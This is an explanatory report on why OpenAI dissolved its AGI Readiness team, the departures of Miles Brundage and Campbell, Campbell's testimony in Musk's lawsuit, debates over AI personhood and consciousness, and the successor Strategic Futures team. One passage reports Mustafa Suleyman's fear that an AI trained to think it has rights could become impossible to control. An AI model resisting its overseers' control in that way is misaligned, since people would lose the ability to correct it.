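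Some issues Campbell raised would arise even if no AI system ever feels anything. People were already becoming deeply attached to AI girlfriends and boyfriends, and she asked what should happen when a company decides to shut one down. In that case, the user's interests could be the only ones at stake, so consumer protection might be enough.

Corporations have legal rights and responsibilities although everyone knows they are not people, and some campaigners want similar status for rivers and mountains. Campbell wondered whether an AI system that makes transactions might need something comparable. The white paper mentioned legal personhood with compulsory insurance as one of the "more radical or bespoke" proposals, but argued that a human or an organisation should remain accountable. Campbell's suggestion is compatible with that only if the agent's legal status adds to its owner's liability.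 If it replaced that liability, a company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with no money to pay damages.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject personhood for frontier AI systems altogether, calling it unjustified and disastrous. They examine both corporate-style personhood and personhood based on consciousness, and recommend that natural persons stay in control. Specialists who take digital minds seriously are cautious too, and almost all the experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* thought it was too early to legislate.

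OpenAI seems to have published nothing from her team's work on digital minds, which Campbell had said was in its "very, very early days". Even less is on record about AI and epistemics, the third subject in her Roots of Progress Institute profile. The closest published material is a passage in the white paper about the risk that agents with the same bias might all suppress the same news article.

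OpenAI has since addressed consciousness, mostly as a question of product design. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a 2025 essay, OpenAI's Joanne Jang separated whether a model is conscious from whether it seems conscious to users. Jang gave no definite answer to the first question, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*. Jang also wrote that a model shaped to appear conscious might pass virtually any test for consciousness, and that OpenAI wouldn't want to release one. The company aimed for models that were warm without implying an inner life.

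The company's rules for its models take a similar line. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool". A forum post by Diacoumis welcomed a change to the Spec that encourages models to express uncertainty about their own consciousness, which they would once have denied. The change covers only what models tell users and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything if they turn out to be conscious. In June, OpenAI (2026) issued a public policy agenda whose principles deal with what AI does for humans, and include spreading power widely and helping people to prosper.

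Elsewhere the subject has become a public quarrel, much as Campbell predicted. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2026) attacked Anthropic for telling its model Claude, in a training document, that its moral status is uncertain. He says flatly that AIs are not conscious, and fears that a system trained to think it might have rights would be impossible to control. The concern about control deserves an answer even from people who don't share his certainty about consciousness. But it is an objection to what companies teach their models, whereas Campbell's team was trying to find out how to tell whether a model's interests matter.

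## Why was the team dissolved, why did Campbell leave, and what became of its work?

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. In an essay explaining why, he also announced that his team was closing. He gave three reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most.

He wanted more time and more freedom to publish. He could not get to some research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent and its output so closely examined that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He accepted that a company needs some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies, but he felt the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. When someone in the industry warns that AI is improving quickly and governments should hurry, listeners often dismiss it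 as hype. Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board where OpenAI fell short, and he thought he could do more about the world's readiness from outside.

The last reason has a less friendly interpretation. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a critical newsletter article from the time, quotes a commentator who doubted that Brundage had run out of advice and concluded that OpenAI's executives weren't listening. That is possible, but Brundage also praised recent appointments to the board and thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should. Obsolete suggests he might have held back criticism to avoid scaring careful people away from the company, but this theory is hard to test because it would fit nearly anything he wrote.

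Brundage's judgement that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI got most of the attention. It sounds more like an accusation when quoted alone, without his next remark that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial. But he also thought the remaining gaps were big enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

In his message to staff, which Obsolete reproduced, Brundage wrote that people overestimate the downsides of raising concerns and that staff had an obligation to speak up. He also expected decisions about internal deployment to become more important, and OpenAI has since introduced a separate safety review for internal deployment.

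### Who closed the team?

The Economic Research sub-team, which Brundage said had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently", moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. AGI Readiness had therefore begun to shrink before Brundage announced his departure. The remaining staff were to join other teams, which he did not name. He was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

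heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* reported that OpenAI gave no reasons for dissolving the team. A spokesperson told Quartz that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to pursue policy research outside the industry and was "deeply grateful for his contributions". Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) reported that the company offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

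Meyer called the closure a further sign of OpenAI's "shifting focus on safety". Superalignment had already closed in May, and by August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI when the papers came out were still there. Obsolete acknowledges that five years is a long time at a start-up. The company had also grown from 770 to about 1,700 employees in the previous year.

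The pattern doesn't explain why this particular team closed. Meyer also offers a more ordinary explanation, known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered," in which a growing company hires senior people who take over parts of an early employee's job. OpenAI had hired Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane to deal with governments and Chatterji to run its economics work. Meanwhile, Brundage's remit had narrowed from safety testing methods and current AI governance to AGI alone. Meyer speculated that losing the economists was the final straw. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions.

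Brundage thought some policy research is better done outside a company. In his essay, for example, he argued that treating AI as a race between democracies and autocracies would encourage companies to cut corners on safety and make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Obsolete counts Sam Altman among the people promoting such a race, so a researcher would understandably rather publish that argument from outside OpenAI. But Brundage thought this applied more often to policy research than to safety and security work, and he wanted some people to stay at OpenAI and push for good policies. His view is a reason to move some of the team's research elsewhere, but not to close the team.

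Nobody seems to have said publicly who decided to dissolve the team, or whether Brundage's resignation led to the closure or the closure led to his resignation. OpenAI was already reorganizing this part of the company before he resigned, having appointed Chatterji and announced Mission Alignment. A team built around a senior adviser is also easy to break up once the adviser leaves, but OpenAI could have appointed a new leader, such as Campbell, who already ran a sub-team.

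### Campbell's farewell message

Campbell stayed for about another month. At the end of November 2024, she published the message she had posted on Slack to tell her colleagues why she was leaving. She wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside. She was glad the company had supported "the neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" she had done on dangerous capabilities, agents and digital sentience, and a little heartbroken that she could see no place to continue it there. She was also unsettled by some of the changes of the past year and the loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture.

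When she left, Campbell advised her colleagues to remember that the mission is not simply to build AGI, because much work remains to make sure it benefits humanity. She asked them to take seriously the prospect that OpenAI's current approach to safety won't be enough for the far more powerful systems that might arrive this decade. She also advised them to try to say true things even when they were inconvenient, and to behave with appropriate gravity because what they were building was "not just another tech product".

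Campbell's warning about safety methods carries some weight because she had worked on those methods herself. One question she wanted to think about next was how much evaluations can contribute to safety and where they fall short. She did not claim that OpenAI had released a dangerous model or that anybody had suppressed her work.

Campbell's reasons for leaving partly overlap with Brundage's. He left a job that still existed because he wanted to do other things, while she left after her team was dissolved. Her message reads as though she might have stayed if OpenAI had kept a place for her research. She took a break and later joined Eleos AI Research.

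### The former employees' brief

Campbell criticized OpenAI more openly in the spring. On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief from Campbell and eleven other former OpenAI employees. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the court their arguments. The twelve accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. The immediate issue was OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm.

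One signatory, Todor Markov, used the harshest language, in a separate declaration. He said that OpenAI's charter, which promises to put safety before a race to AGI, had served as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff and had done nothing to restrain the company. He also called Altman "a person of low integrity". Campbell signed the brief, but these statements were Markov's own. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, which might make a reader wary, but much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

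OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would continue to exist and its mission would stay the same. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. Anthropic already had that structure. But the critics also cared about how much control the nonprofit would keep, and that became one of the issues at the trial.

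### Campbell's testimony

Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify in Oakland, California, on Thursday 7 May 2026. *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that a former safety employee testified that day. Campbell said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products during her years there. Her old team had worried about a few companies controlling too much AI capability. She told the jury that without that kind of work, it "would be difficult to achieve the mission".

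Campbell said staff had the chance to find other jobs within OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said about half her team left the company instead of taking another post, according to Business Insider's report, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Neither report gives the team's size, so half may have been only a few people.

The Mendocino Voice misdates the closures of AGI Readiness and Superalignment, which makes them look like a single decision. It reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both teams would close, but Superalignment had closed in May of that year, and Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness in October.

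When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Campbell was one of more than 700 employees who signed a letter calling for his return. Her signature was awkward for the side that later called her as a witness. She explained that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her fear was reasonable, given that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the same jury he had been trying to make sure Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined Microsoft rather than start a new competitor, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage. Once Altman was back, Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

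During cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell about computing power, which the company gets in vast amounts through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that developing commercial AI products required it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Much of the dispute depends on this point. OpenAI needs enormous sums of money if its mission is to build AGI itself, and selling products is one way to get them. But if the mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, policy research also serves the mission and costs very little by comparison.

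Campbell's farewell message favoured the second version, and OpenAI's stated mission supports her view. But her answer leaves out that her team could test dangerous capabilities and advise on how to release advanced models because it worked at a company that could afford to build them. A small policy institute with no models would have had less to test and fewer decisions to influence.

Campbell also agreed that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. That undermines Musk as a champion of AI safety, but OpenAI could still have broken its promises even if its approach was better than xAI's.

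Elizabeth Lopatto, a reporter at The Verge, found Campbell hard to take seriously. Lopatto thought it had become clear by 2024 that AGI was impossible, so a team preparing for it was no great loss. This is a poor defence of OpenAI, because the company was still trying to build AGI when it closed the team. Lopatto's better objection was that Campbell had been neither a director nor an executive, and had not witnessed any decision that affected Musk's donations. Campbell could describe how OpenAI changed, but had no direct knowledge of what its founders had promised Musk.

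On 18 May, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit expired, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never had to decide how much weight to give Campbell's evidence, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Musk said he planned to appeal, KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

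### Where the work went

The trial also produced OpenAI's fullest account of who took over the research. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified that other teams were doing some of the work of both Superalignment and AGI Readiness. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), The Verge's item on his testimony, lists the groups he described. They build guardrails and run evaluations, apply the Preparedness Framework, train models to follow human values, write the rules for how models should behave, and carry out investigations. Dangerous capability evaluations fit easily into that list, but research on what AI will do to society, or on how governments should regulate OpenAI, has no obvious place in it.

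Altman announced Mission Alignment, the team that was to receive some of the projects, on 25 September 2024. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. There is no public list of the projects, so it is not possible to trace what happened to any that Brundage handed over. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" but had left the company by 8 July, according to a Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

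Economic Research has fared better, at least as an organisation. In December 2025, the group was at the centre of a dispute described in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. The accusation could be true even if the research expanded, because a larger team can publish more papers and still hold back unwelcome ones. The complaint went further than that of Brundage, who had thought some limits on publication were reasonable.

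Steven Adler, who co-wrote the white paper on agents with Brundage and Campbell, also left OpenAI. Goldman lists him among the former employees who signed the 2025 brief.

The closest thing to a successor is Strategic Futures, a small team that OpenAI created in 2026 under Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the White House. Ball announced that he would start the job on 6 July in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

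| | AGI Readiness | Strategic Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare OpenAI and the world for increasingly capable AI | Shape policy on the most advanced AI, both inside OpenAI and in public |
| Subjects | Agents, dangerous capabilities, digital minds and, until shortly before the closure, economics | Catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, relations between AI companies, governments and society |
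| Place in the company | Its head advised the executives and the board | Reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon |

Both remits cover OpenAI's own conduct as well as public policy, and Ball wants people from many disciplines, much as Policy Research did. His team is to work with the technical staff, Preparedness, the lawyers and the company's leaders. It also has a more direct role in politics, because its own job includes proposals for legislation, whereas Policy Research passed its proposals to Global Affairs. Ball singles out the US federal government as especially important. He does not mention digital minds or AI's effect on how people come to know things, two of the subjects Campbell's sub-team had taken up. He may still add them, but nobody is required to work on them.

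Brundage wrote that regulation leaves many decisions about advanced AI to the people inside the companies, and Ball similarly expects some of the most important ones to be made there. Brundage still left to work on policy from outside, while Ball concluded that he could not develop his ideas further without working inside a company. Ball stresses that this was true of his own career and that other people can do good policy work elsewhere.

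Ball also negotiated editorial independence, an issue that had helped to drive Brundage out. He can publish his newsletter, his posts on X and his forthcoming book without OpenAI's approval or editing, and he can disagree with the company in public. He would not have taken the job otherwise. The agreement makes exceptions for confidential plans and some lawsuits, so he might be unable to comment on a case like Musk's. He does not say whether the researchers he hires will have the same freedom, or who will review the papers they write for OpenAI.
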